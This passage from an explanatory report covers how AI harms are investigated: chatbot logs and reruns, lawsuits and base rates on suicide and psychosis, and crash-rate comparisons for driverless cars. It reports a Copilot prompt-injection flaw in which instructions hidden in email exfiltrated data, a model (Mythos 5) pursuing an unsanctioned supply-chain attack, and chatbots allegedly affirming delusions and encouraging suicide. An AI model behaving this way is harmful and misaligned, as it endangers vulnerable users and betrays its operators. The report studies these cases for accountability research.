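| Model version, random seed and temperature (a setting that controls randomness) | Whether investigators can reproduce the answer |

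A reasoning trace is imperfect evidence because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. Without one, though, basic questions about an incident can go unanswered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Public information doesn't show whether the system failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's or recognized them and complied anyway, and the two faults could need different fixes.

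*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that investigators need organisational records of, for example, who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. These records can show why nobody caught the error. Editors at the AIID, who apply their own version of the but-for test to published sources, will rarely see any of this material.

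Companies also don't keep logs indefinitely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers choose to have no data kept. If an injury comes to light after two months, the company may therefore have no record of the interaction. Keeping everything for years would help investigators, but it would also mean storing millions of private conversations about illness, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names doesn't fully protect the people in such data.

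### Running the system again

A doctor can't return Mrs Reed to the morning of her first tablet, but engineers can return the chatbot to it. If they have the same model and settings, they can enter the same messages and change one thing. Suppose the chatbot had read a web page with the wrong dose. In 1,000 reruns with the page, it gives the wrong answer 150 times. In 1,000 without it, it does so 5 times. The excess fraction is

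$$1-\frac{5}{150} \approx 0.97$$

so the page was very probably a but-for cause of the wrong answer. Comparisons between groups of people are open to confounding, but here the engineers chose which runs included the page and kept everything else the same. Few other fields can experiment like this on the very thing that is under suspicion. Investigators may need to explain an AI system's actions as well as its answers. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, examined why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

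Random outputs complicate the results. The answer Mrs Reed saw was one draw from many possible answers, so reruns show how often the chatbot makes the mistake, not what it "would have" replied to her. A rare error may not reappear at all. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 reruns will all be correct:

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

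A company could honestly report that it had failed to reproduce the error, and its chatbot could still have made it.

The original model may also be unavailable, since companies withdraw old models and update current ones, and a newer version could behave differently. An exact rerun might also need the surrounding software, any web pages involved, and stored memories from earlier conversations. Sometimes even the developer can't isolate the cause. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI wrote that changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

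The party under suspicion usually holds the logs and the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings, and recommends secure programmes that would give investigators access to the system in serious cases. Mrs Reed may have her own copy of the conversation, but not the system prompt or the reasoning trace. A court can order a company to hand over records, but this doesn't help if the company deleted them months earlier under its normal policy.

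Even with a perfect rerun, engineers can show only that the chatbot would have replied "once a week" without the faulty web page, not that Mrs Reed would then have taken one tablet a week. Researchers could estimate roughly how persuasive the wrong answer was by showing it and the correctly labelled box to 1,000 volunteers and asking what they would do. But the volunteers' answers may be a poor guide to Mrs Reed's behaviour, because they would know that they were in a study and that nobody would swallow anything, while she was alone in her kitchen with a new diagnosis and sore hands.

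## Do chatbots cause suicides and psychosis, and how could we tell?

Some families have found long chatbot conversations on the phone or computer of a relative who died by suicide, and a few of these logs contain replies that no counsellor would defend. The logs make it plausible that chatbots contributed to some deaths, but they can't show whether chatbots have raised or lowered the total number of suicides. Nobody seems to have measured that another way. The evidence on psychosis is thinner and consists mostly of case reports and news stories.

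### Allegations, settlements and findings

Most of the known cases come from lawsuits. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI under one judge. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December. The parties still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to stricter liability, or a service.

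The number of lawsuits can't be used as a count of suicides, because some lawsuits concern people who survived or deaths of a different kind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a plaintiffs' motion in which five of eight cases were wrongful death claims, for people aged 16 to 48. In EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the parents' claim is about medical advice.

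Eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so they could probably win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints have large identical passages. Counting these as eight independent accusations would be the recycled-source mistake.

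Settlements are hard to interpret because a company might settle because it expects to lose, or just to keep its internal emails from being read out in court. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle several lawsuits over harm to teenagers (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). One was from the mother of Sewell Setzer, who died at 14. Dawn reported that the settlements covered cases in four states and the terms were not disclosed.

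A British inquest has come closer to a finding. Luca Walker, aged 16, died by suicide after asking ChatGPT about methods the night before. An investigating police officer told the inquest that Walker had sidestepped the chatbot's suggestion to contact a helpline and that it then answered him. Patient Safety Learning reproduces this evidence and reports that the coroner was concerned about the impact of AI software. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's AIM entry, *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), goes further, stating that the chatbot's failure "directly contributed to his death". The police evidence establishes what Walker asked and what ChatGPT answered, but not whether he would have lived without the answer.

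Coroners do sometimes judge whether something influenced a suicide. In the case of Leo Barber, another 16-year-old, the coroner concluded that a pro-suicide website had probably reinforced his decision, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Inquest into self-inflicted death of 16-year-old Leo Barber*. The coroner attributed his intention to a severe decline in his mental state over several months. No chatbot was involved, but the finding is a useful model because the coroner treated outside encouragement as one influence on someone who was already very ill. The finding does not meet the but-for test, since a person might have made the same decision without the reinforcement.

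| Person | Chatbot | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Character.AI | Settlement agreed in January, terms undisclosed |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | Allegations in the coordinated lawsuits |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | Allegations in a lawsuit filed in October |
| Christian Faith Madison, 29 | ChatGPT | Allegations in a lawsuit filed in July |
| Luca Walker, 16 | ChatGPT | Police evidence about the log, heard at an inquest |

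### What the logs contain

Walker's log suggests the simplest mechanism: a chatbot gives dangerous information to someone about to use it. He might have found the same information elsewhere, but a search engine would have taken longer, and delay can matter when a crisis is temporary.

Madison's family argues that ChatGPT fuelled her religious delusions. According to the lawsuit, when she questioned her own state of mind, the chatbot told her that she was "prophetic", not delusional, and later described her death as surrender instead of suicide. Landymore (2026) quotes several such replies in *Public Horrified as OpenAI Pushes "Child After Child Into the Grave"*. If they are accurate, the chatbot argued her out of her doubts, which would be much stronger evidence of causation than her heavy use of ChatGPT.

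Mathias Habib, who lived in Lebanon, had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023. His family's lawsuit alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot became a kind of philosophy mentor and raised dark existential ideas unprompted. The lawsuit also alleges that it continued the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself, and that it helped him schedule social media posts for after his death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

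The word count alone proves little, because a boy who was already preoccupied with these ideas would also have produced it. The timestamps are more useful. If the full log shows that the chatbot introduced the dark ideas and his messages turned darker only afterwards, that would support the family's account. If he was writing that way first, the chatbot may have been responding to ideas he already had. Lawyers for either side can choose a few striking messages from thousands, so an independent reader would need the whole log.

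A chatbot could also do harm by taking the place of a person who would have helped. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without the chatbot, she might have told one of them. She might also have told nobody, in which case the chatbot displaced no one. Even if every reply in the chat log was kind, we can't tell from it which would have happened.

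### How many users would die by suicide anyway?

The US suicide rate was 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 and has stayed close to that since. To find the expected number of deaths among chatbot users, we also need to know how many users there are. Platforms' own totals are a poor source, because someone who uses ChatGPT at work, Gemini on a phone and Claude at home counts three times. Surveys count people. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT, which is about 90 million people. If chatbots had no effect and users had the national suicide rate, the expected number of suicides among them each year would be

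$$90{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{14.2}{100{,}000} = 12{,}780$$

or about 35 a day.

This is a rough figure. The survey's 34% includes people who tried ChatGPT once, and leaves out teenagers and people who use only other chatbots. The share has probably grown since the survey. The national rate includes young children, who very rarely die by suicide, so the rate for adults is higher. Users also tend to be younger than other adults, and some may have started because they were lonely or ill. The table shows how much these uncertainties matter.

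| US users | 12 per 100,000 | 14.2 per 100,000 | 18 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 7,200 | 8,520 | 10,800 |
| 90 million | 10,800 | 12,780 | 16,200 |
| 150 million | 18,000 | 21,300 | 27,000 |

Landymore reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had been "linked to" more than 20 deaths. Those deaths happened over several years and in more than one country, yet we would expect more than 20 US users to die by suicide in a single day. The documented cases therefore can't establish that chatbots have increased the total number of suicides.

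Reported cases can't rule out that chatbots cause suicides, either. If chatbots caused 500 additional US suicides a year, the total among 90 million users would rise by about 4%, to 13,280. Most of those 500 families might never look at the chat history, and most who did would not call a lawyer or a journalist. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes the death of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who had allegedly become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, and his former partner's wish for everyone to know what happened. If nobody comes forward about a similar death, it is not counted among the reported cases.

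Even if chatbots did no harm, their logs would include many distressing conversations. About 5.2% of US adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, which would be 4.7 million of the 90 million users. If only one in ten of the users who died by suicide had told a chatbot about their plans, there would be nearly 1,300 such logs every year. So it isn't surprising to find a log in which someone discusses suicide shortly before death. But these base rates don't explain a reply that encourages suicide. Such a reply may have made no difference, but investigators know to test whether it did, and engineers know which behavior to fix.

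The same reasoning applies to psychosis. A typical estimate is that about 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 22,500 of these users would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would talk to a chatbot while they were becoming ill.

### Reviews of reviews, and cases that are not patients

In October 2026 the news site Futurism published *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), with a headline that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms". The article covered a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The paper links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts, and also mentions possible benefits such as short-term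 relief from loneliness. It draws on existing research, so it can't provide stronger evidence of causation than the studies it reviews, although the headline's last words, "New Research Finds", suggest a new measurement of harm.

Some of the literature relies on news stories. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm and concluded that the reports cluster around suicide among young people and can't establish causality. Of the 60 articles with the relevant information, 51 included calls for regulation. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, which seems to describe the same review, reports that suicide made up more than half of the cases whose severity was clear. It warns that this reflects what gets reported, not how often harm happens. Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide, so the press is almost certainly covering the most severe cases of whatever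 harm exists.

Other reviews count papers. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found nine articles that note a risk of emotional dependence, but all nine could note that risk without reporting any new patients.

It also matters what a paper counts as a case. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* synthesizes 35 cases and proposes that chatbots and users can form a delusional feedback loop. But the 35 are not all patients with chatbot-induced delusions. Case 34 is a 2005 study of long-term relationships with computer characters, and case 35 is a 2018 study of an app for people with stress, anxiety and depression. Both were published years before ChatGPT was released.

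Clinical reports do exist. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* cites one patient whose psychosis began around a period of immersive chatbot use, but describes the direct evidence as limited, consisting mainly of case reports and conceptual work. *Technological folie à deux* explains how chatbots might contribute. They tend to agree with users and play along with them, while some mental illnesses make it harder to revise a false belief. A man who suspects that his neighbours are spying on him might ask a chatbot about it, receive a sympathetic answer, and return the next night with more evidence. Each time, the chatbot would be responding to a slightly stronger belief.

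This is plausible, and logs like Madison's fit it, but psychosis could produce the same log without any contribution from the chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and notes that lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and compulsive use may come before the marked deterioration. These could be early effects of the chatbot, but they are also familiar early signs of psychosis and mania. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that a chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Mania often makes people talkative and sleepless, so a sharp rise in messages at three in the morning may be a symptom, even if the chatbot's replies then made him worse.

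### Did distress lead to use, or use to distress?

An invented survey shows how misleading a simple correlation can be. Of 1,000 people, 200 are distressed, and chatbots have no effect on anyone. Half of the distressed people use chatbots heavily, because they want somebody to talk to, and one in eight of the others do. Heavy users are therefore four times as likely as other people to be distressed.

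| | Distressed | Not distressed | Share distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |

Heavy chatbot users are four times as likely to be distressed, entirely because distress led to use. Asking people only once about their mood and chatbot use can't show whether distress led to use or use led to distress.

Randomised trials can show whether chatbots cause harm if they randomise whether or how much people use them. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT, with text or voice, and to different topics of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but participants chose how long to use it, so this result is only a correlation. The trial also couldn't compare using a chatbot with not using one, because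 everyone had one.

Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems either to use a chatbot designed for therapy or to wait, and symptoms improved more in the chatbot group. Because chance decided who got the chatbot, the result can't be explained by people's symptoms affecting whether they used it. But the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist. Whether a chatbot helps may also depend on the product, and a general-purpose one may behave very differently from one built for therapy. Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) tested 29 commercial mental health chatbots with messages from a simulated suicidal user and judged none of the responses adequate.

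No trial of this size could detect an effect on suicide. At the national rate, 210 people would have about 0.03 suicides in a year. Even if their risk were ten times as high, most such trials would record no suicides in either group. Improvements in mood are encouraging, but a chatbot could make most users feel slightly better and still push a few towards suicide.

The best-known evidence that chatbots prevent suicide is also a correlation at most. In a survey of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 said it helped them avoid suicide. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* cites this as a benefit that lawmakers ignore. The finding deserves attention, but the survey couldn't include users who had died by suicide, whether Replika failed to help them or contributed to their deaths. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because nobody sues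 over a suicide that a chatbot prevented. Both the 30 users and the bereaved families are judging what would have happened without the chatbot, and they have no way to check.

No published cohort or case-control study seems to compare suicide deaths among chatbot users and similar non-users. The psychiatrist John Torous told the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* that researchers have neither a list of the harms AI has caused nor methods to measure them. He also wanted more attention to harms less extreme than suicide, which would be easier to study because they are much more common.

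### Encouragement, blame and the baseline

People who blame chatbots can reasonably object that population baselines don't settle individual cases. If a man spent weeks telling a suicidal teenager that death was noble, nobody would excuse him because thousands of other teenagers had died without his advice. A chat log can show exactly what a chatbot told one person. In the invented case of Mrs Reed, seeing the log raised the probability that the chatbot had caused her overdose from about 50% to 99%.

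The families also have a good argument for comparing what happened with what would have happened if the chatbot had been better designed. Excess deaths measure the difference between a world with chatbots and one without. But a company can choose how its chatbot replies, so a family may fairly ask whether their son would have lived if it had replied well. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, told Focal News that the companies had deliberately put "emotional intimacy over safety". Suppose that chatbots prevented 300 suicides, caused 300 others, and could have prevented 600 with better design. The excess would be zero, but the families of the 300 people whose suicides chatbots caused would still have a strong case.

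If the quotations are accurate and complete enough, the conduct in the worst logs is indefensible whatever the total turns out to be. It doesn't follow that the conduct caused the death. In Mrs Reed's case, the 99% came from how often patients followed the wrong answer and how often others made the same mistake unaided. Nobody knows the equivalent rates for a chatbot that romanticises death.

Sceptics argue that suicide is poorly understood. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a literature review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before. It also describes a psychiatrist, Igor Galynker, who lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years, none of whom had told him they intended to harm themselves. Sceptics conclude that if a specialist who knew the patients could not predict their suicides, a lawyer reading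 a chat log afterwards should not be so sure of the cause.

This is a good reason to doubt confident stories about individual deaths. It's a weaker reason to think chatbots are harmless, because an event can have causes even if nobody can predict it. Doctors can't predict which smokers will get lung cancer, even though smoking causes it. The argument also undermines the claim that Replika saved 30 people, since the survivors understand suicide no better than the experts. Techdirt itself accepts that some conversations could make a crisis worse.

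Its stronger point is that companies could also do harm by overreacting. More than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and many of them have no therapist. If companies that fear lawsuits make their chatbots end every difficult conversation with a helpline number, some users may feel rejected and stop talking to anyone. Researchers would have to test this claim in the same way as the claim that chatbots kill people, and a sound test could partly settle both.

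### Studies that could decide it

The most direct method is to link usage records to death registers. With users' consent or strict privacy controls, a company could send encrypted identities to a health agency, which would match them to deaths and publish only totals. Researchers would compare users with similar non-users. Registers list some suicides as accidents, but this would bias the comparison only if it happened more often in one group. It might happen less often among users, for example, if coroners read their chat logs and recognised more of the suicides.

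The sample size needed is a serious obstacle. Detecting a 10% difference in suicide rates in the general population takes about 12 million people in each group. A study of people at high risk would need fewer. If 300 in every 100,000 recently discharged psychiatric patients die by suicide each year, a study would need about 550,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase, or about 67,000 to detect a 30% increase.

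Loneliness and illness would still distort the comparison, because they can lead people both to chatbots and to suicide. Researchers could record people's symptoms before they first use a chatbot, and compare those who were equally ill then. They could also compare rates of a death that chatbots shouldn't cause, such as death from a cancer diagnosed years earlier. If chatbot users died of those cancers 10% more often than the comparison group, the groups would differ in some way unrelated to chatbots, and a 10% excess of suicides would be little evidence that chatbots cause suicide.

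Another approach is to compare people with themselves. In a case-crossover study, researchers take people who had a crisis and compare the hours just before it with an earlier period in the same person's life. Imagine 1,000 people treated after a suicide attempt. Of these, 240 had a long chatbot session on the night before the attempt but not on the same weekday four weeks earlier, and for 120 it was the other way round. The others had the same pattern on both nights and drop out of the comparison. The estimated odds ratio is

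$$\frac{240}{120} = 2$$

This removes the influence of anything that stays the same over four weeks, such as childhood trauma or a long-standing illness, but not the influence of recent changes. If someone loses a job, stops sleeping and starts talking to a chatbot all night, the ratio could be 2 even though the chatbot had no effect.

Service outages could help show whether chatbots cause crises, because their timing doesn't depend on users' moods. If chatbots do cause crises, emergency visits by heavy users might fall while the service is down. However, *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that losing a chatbot suddenly can itself cause grief or something like withdrawal. This makes people who have just lost a chatbot a poor comparison for people who never had one. A rise in visits during an outage could mean that the chatbot had been protecting people, or that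 it had made them dependent.

Staggered safety updates look most promising. Companies often release a new version gradually, and they could choose at random who gets it first. Suppose OpenAI gave an update to half of its 90 million US users three months before the rest. With no effect, each half would have about 1,600 suicides in that time. If $E$ is the number expected in each half, the smallest difference that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

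$$2.8\sqrt{2E} = 2.8\sqrt{3{,}200} \approx 158$$

deaths, or about 10% of the number expected in each half. The study would be sharper if it concentrated on users who had already discussed suicide with the chatbot. If a tenth of the deaths were in that group, each half would expect 160, and a difference of about 50 would be detectable. The company would have to identify the group before the release, since the update might change who talks about suicide and therefore who gets flagged.

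The company would randomly choose who got the version meant to be safer, so users' existing distress couldn't explain the result. It would have to keep everything else the same and publish the plan in advance so that it couldn't hide an unwelcome result. The ethical objection to making anyone wait for a safer product is weak when the release is gradual anyway and nobody yet knows that the new version is safer. An update that adds more helpline messages, for instance, might be worse.

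Such a study would measure the difference between two versions of a chatbot. Even if the update prevented 50 deaths, the old version could have prevented more deaths than it caused, and the new one could still be causing some. Estimating the total effect requires a comparison with people who don't use chatbots, and that group is shrinking and becoming less typical every year.

Psychosis may be easier to study than suicide, because patients usually survive and can describe what happened. Clinics could ask everyone with a first episode about chatbot use in the previous three months, ask the same of patients with an unrelated illness, and request chat logs from both groups. The dates of the first odd belief, the first sleepless night and the first long conversation would often be on record. One patient's dates might reveal little about cause, but if the long conversations came first in 400 patients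 out of 500, and rarely in the comparison group, it would be hard to argue that the illness had always led to the chatbot use.

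## What can be measured when exposure is recorded, as in automated driving?

Driverless taxis are much easier to study than chatbots. Operators must report crashes to the US government, one of them publishes how far its cars drive, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Researchers can therefore compare crash rates without deciding what caused any particular crash.

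### What companies have to report

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes. It covers automated driving systems, which can drive without human supervision under some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which needs a human ready to take over at all times. A crash can fall under the order if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a report does not establish that automation caused the crash.

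At first, operators of automated cars had to report almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 ended the requirement to report minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, according to ASA's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). The number of reports could therefore have fallen that summer even if the cars drove no better.

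The order was due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* described plans to make it permanent. Reporting has continued past April, since *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used files that run to August 2026.

### Why the totals can't rank companies

Teoh and colleagues work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. They read the reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

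| Company | Crashes | Possibly serious enough for the police | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 18% |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 35% |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 19% |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 19% |

Waymo has by far the most crashes, but the order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough of it to calculate a rate. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, might have been safer or more dangerous per mile than Waymo.

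Even counting crashes takes work. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records and found only 977 separate incidents, partly because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported the same crashes. A human had been driving in 107 of those incidents.

Companies also fill in the form differently. For a car with no human driver, Waymo enters "None" as the operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selects only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Cruise would seem to have had no driverless crashes.

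Towing is also a misleading sign of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was. Jang attributes the difference to operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

The companies write their own crash descriptions, and the wording can influence whoever codes them. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

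### How Waymo gets to 82%

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo researchers described the method in several papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

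Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit and anyone was injured, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. It focuses on injuries because human drivers often don't report minor collisions. About 41% of the collisions Waymo had to report changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

The crash rates for automated and human driving must also count the same thing. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look nearly 80% more dangerous.

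The next step is to compare human and automated driving on similar roads. Waymo bases its human baseline on police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo can't match the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

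Finally, Waymo allows for crashes that human drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo scales up the reported rate:

$$\frac{2.56}{1-0.32} \approx 3.77 \text{ per million miles}$$

The table shows the result with and without this correction. The crash totals follow from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes.

| | With the correction | Without it |
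|---|---|---|
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 2.56 |
| Expected over 271.3 million miles | 1,024 | 696 |
| Waymo's injury crashes | 183 | 183 |
| Difference | 841 | 513 |
| Reduction | 82% | 74% |

Given a count of 183 crashes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 157 to 212 because of chance alone. The 95% interval for the reduction is therefore 79% to 85% with the correction and 70% to 77% without it. These intervals don't overlap, so the correction changes the estimate more than chance does. As with the excess death estimates, neither interval includes uncertainty about the baseline. Waymo acknowledges that it has no simple way to calculate the uncertainty in the 32%, which is a national figure and may not fit its cities.

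Leaving out the correction would understate the reduction, because Waymo must report any alleged injury while many injured people never call the police. A percentage reduction in the 70s or low 80s seems reasonable. Crashes in which an airbag inflated are a useful check, because Waymo doesn't correct that baseline, and the reduction is again 82%. The reduction for serious injuries is 95%, but that figure is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected.

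### Other researchers' comparisons

Teoh and colleagues handled unreported crashes in the opposite way, leaving the human crash figures unchanged and removing Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported. For each Waymo crash, they asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?", supposing the car had no costly sensors or company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the rest.

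This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in 50 million miles through 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes alone, it was 81% lower. Both injury-crash rates are less than half of those on Waymo's page, but the ratio between them is almost the same.

The pooled human rate gives Los Angeles much more weight than its share of Waymo's mileage warrants. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes and a 67% reduction, so the mismatch hardly matters. Injuries of unknown severity matter slightly more. Seven of the 64 crashes involved them, and counting such crashes as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers lowers the 81% to about 75%.

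The studies differ most on San Francisco. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate there was only 35% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate about 76% lower. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is 90%. Waymo's human baseline for San Francisco, even without the correction, is about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo mostly drove in the city itself. Waymo's narrower comparison is better in principle, but it requires knowing where human drivers crash and how far they drive in each part of the city.

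Insurance claims are another check, because they don't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage. These are liability claims, so they mostly cover harm for which somebody held the driver or company responsible, rather than all injury crashes.

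| Comparison | Driverless miles | Main result | Who paid or took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety page | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | IIHS |
| Swiss Re's claims study | 25.3 million | 92% fewer bodily injury claims | Swiss Re and Waymo |

California has also sponsored research, including *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). But every comparison in the table relies on mileage data from Waymo, and the first two also rely on its crash reports. Waymo argues that it is very unlikely to have missed an injury crash, given its sensors and NHTSA's power to investigate. Cruise, however, had to sign a consent order after it failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. An independent audit of Waymo's mileage would be more useful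 than another study of the same data.

### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

A driverless car can crash with nobody inside, which makes an injury less likely. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. In a set of 167 driverless crashes, Jang found that someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in injury rates between automated and human driving.

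Whether to adjust for the number of people in the car depends on the question. Putting fewer people in danger benefits the public, but it doesn't show that the software drives better. Waymo's airbag figures are helpful here because its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates, which removed the need for mileage data and made it possible to include every operator. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one.

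One possible explanation is that automated cars brake abruptly and get hit more often. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, though the interval ran from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the evidence is suggestive at best. In Waymo's newer data, front-to-rear injury crashes were 48% below the baseline, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections.

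### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024 a group of experts met in Washington to discuss how to make such comparisons fair. The result was the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, fifteen recommendations that Scanlon, Teoh, Kidd and colleagues (2025) published in *RAVE Checklist*. Seven of the fifteen authors worked for developers of automated vehicles, including four at Waymo. Because Teoh and Kidd wrote the checklist with Waymo employees, the IIHS study is not entirely separate from Waymo's work on methods.

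Under the checklist, researchers should use matching definitions of a crash and matching measures of exposure, and account for differences in reporting, location, road type and the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly concludes that a mileage figure doesn't make a comparison valid if the baseline comes from different driving.

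Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for human drivers, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for human drivers. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than humans, but the first reduces crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%.

### Tesla's comparisons

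Tesla's quarterly safety reports compared miles per crash using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, to miles per crash without it and to a US average. Tesla also changed some of its past figures, and *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines those changes.

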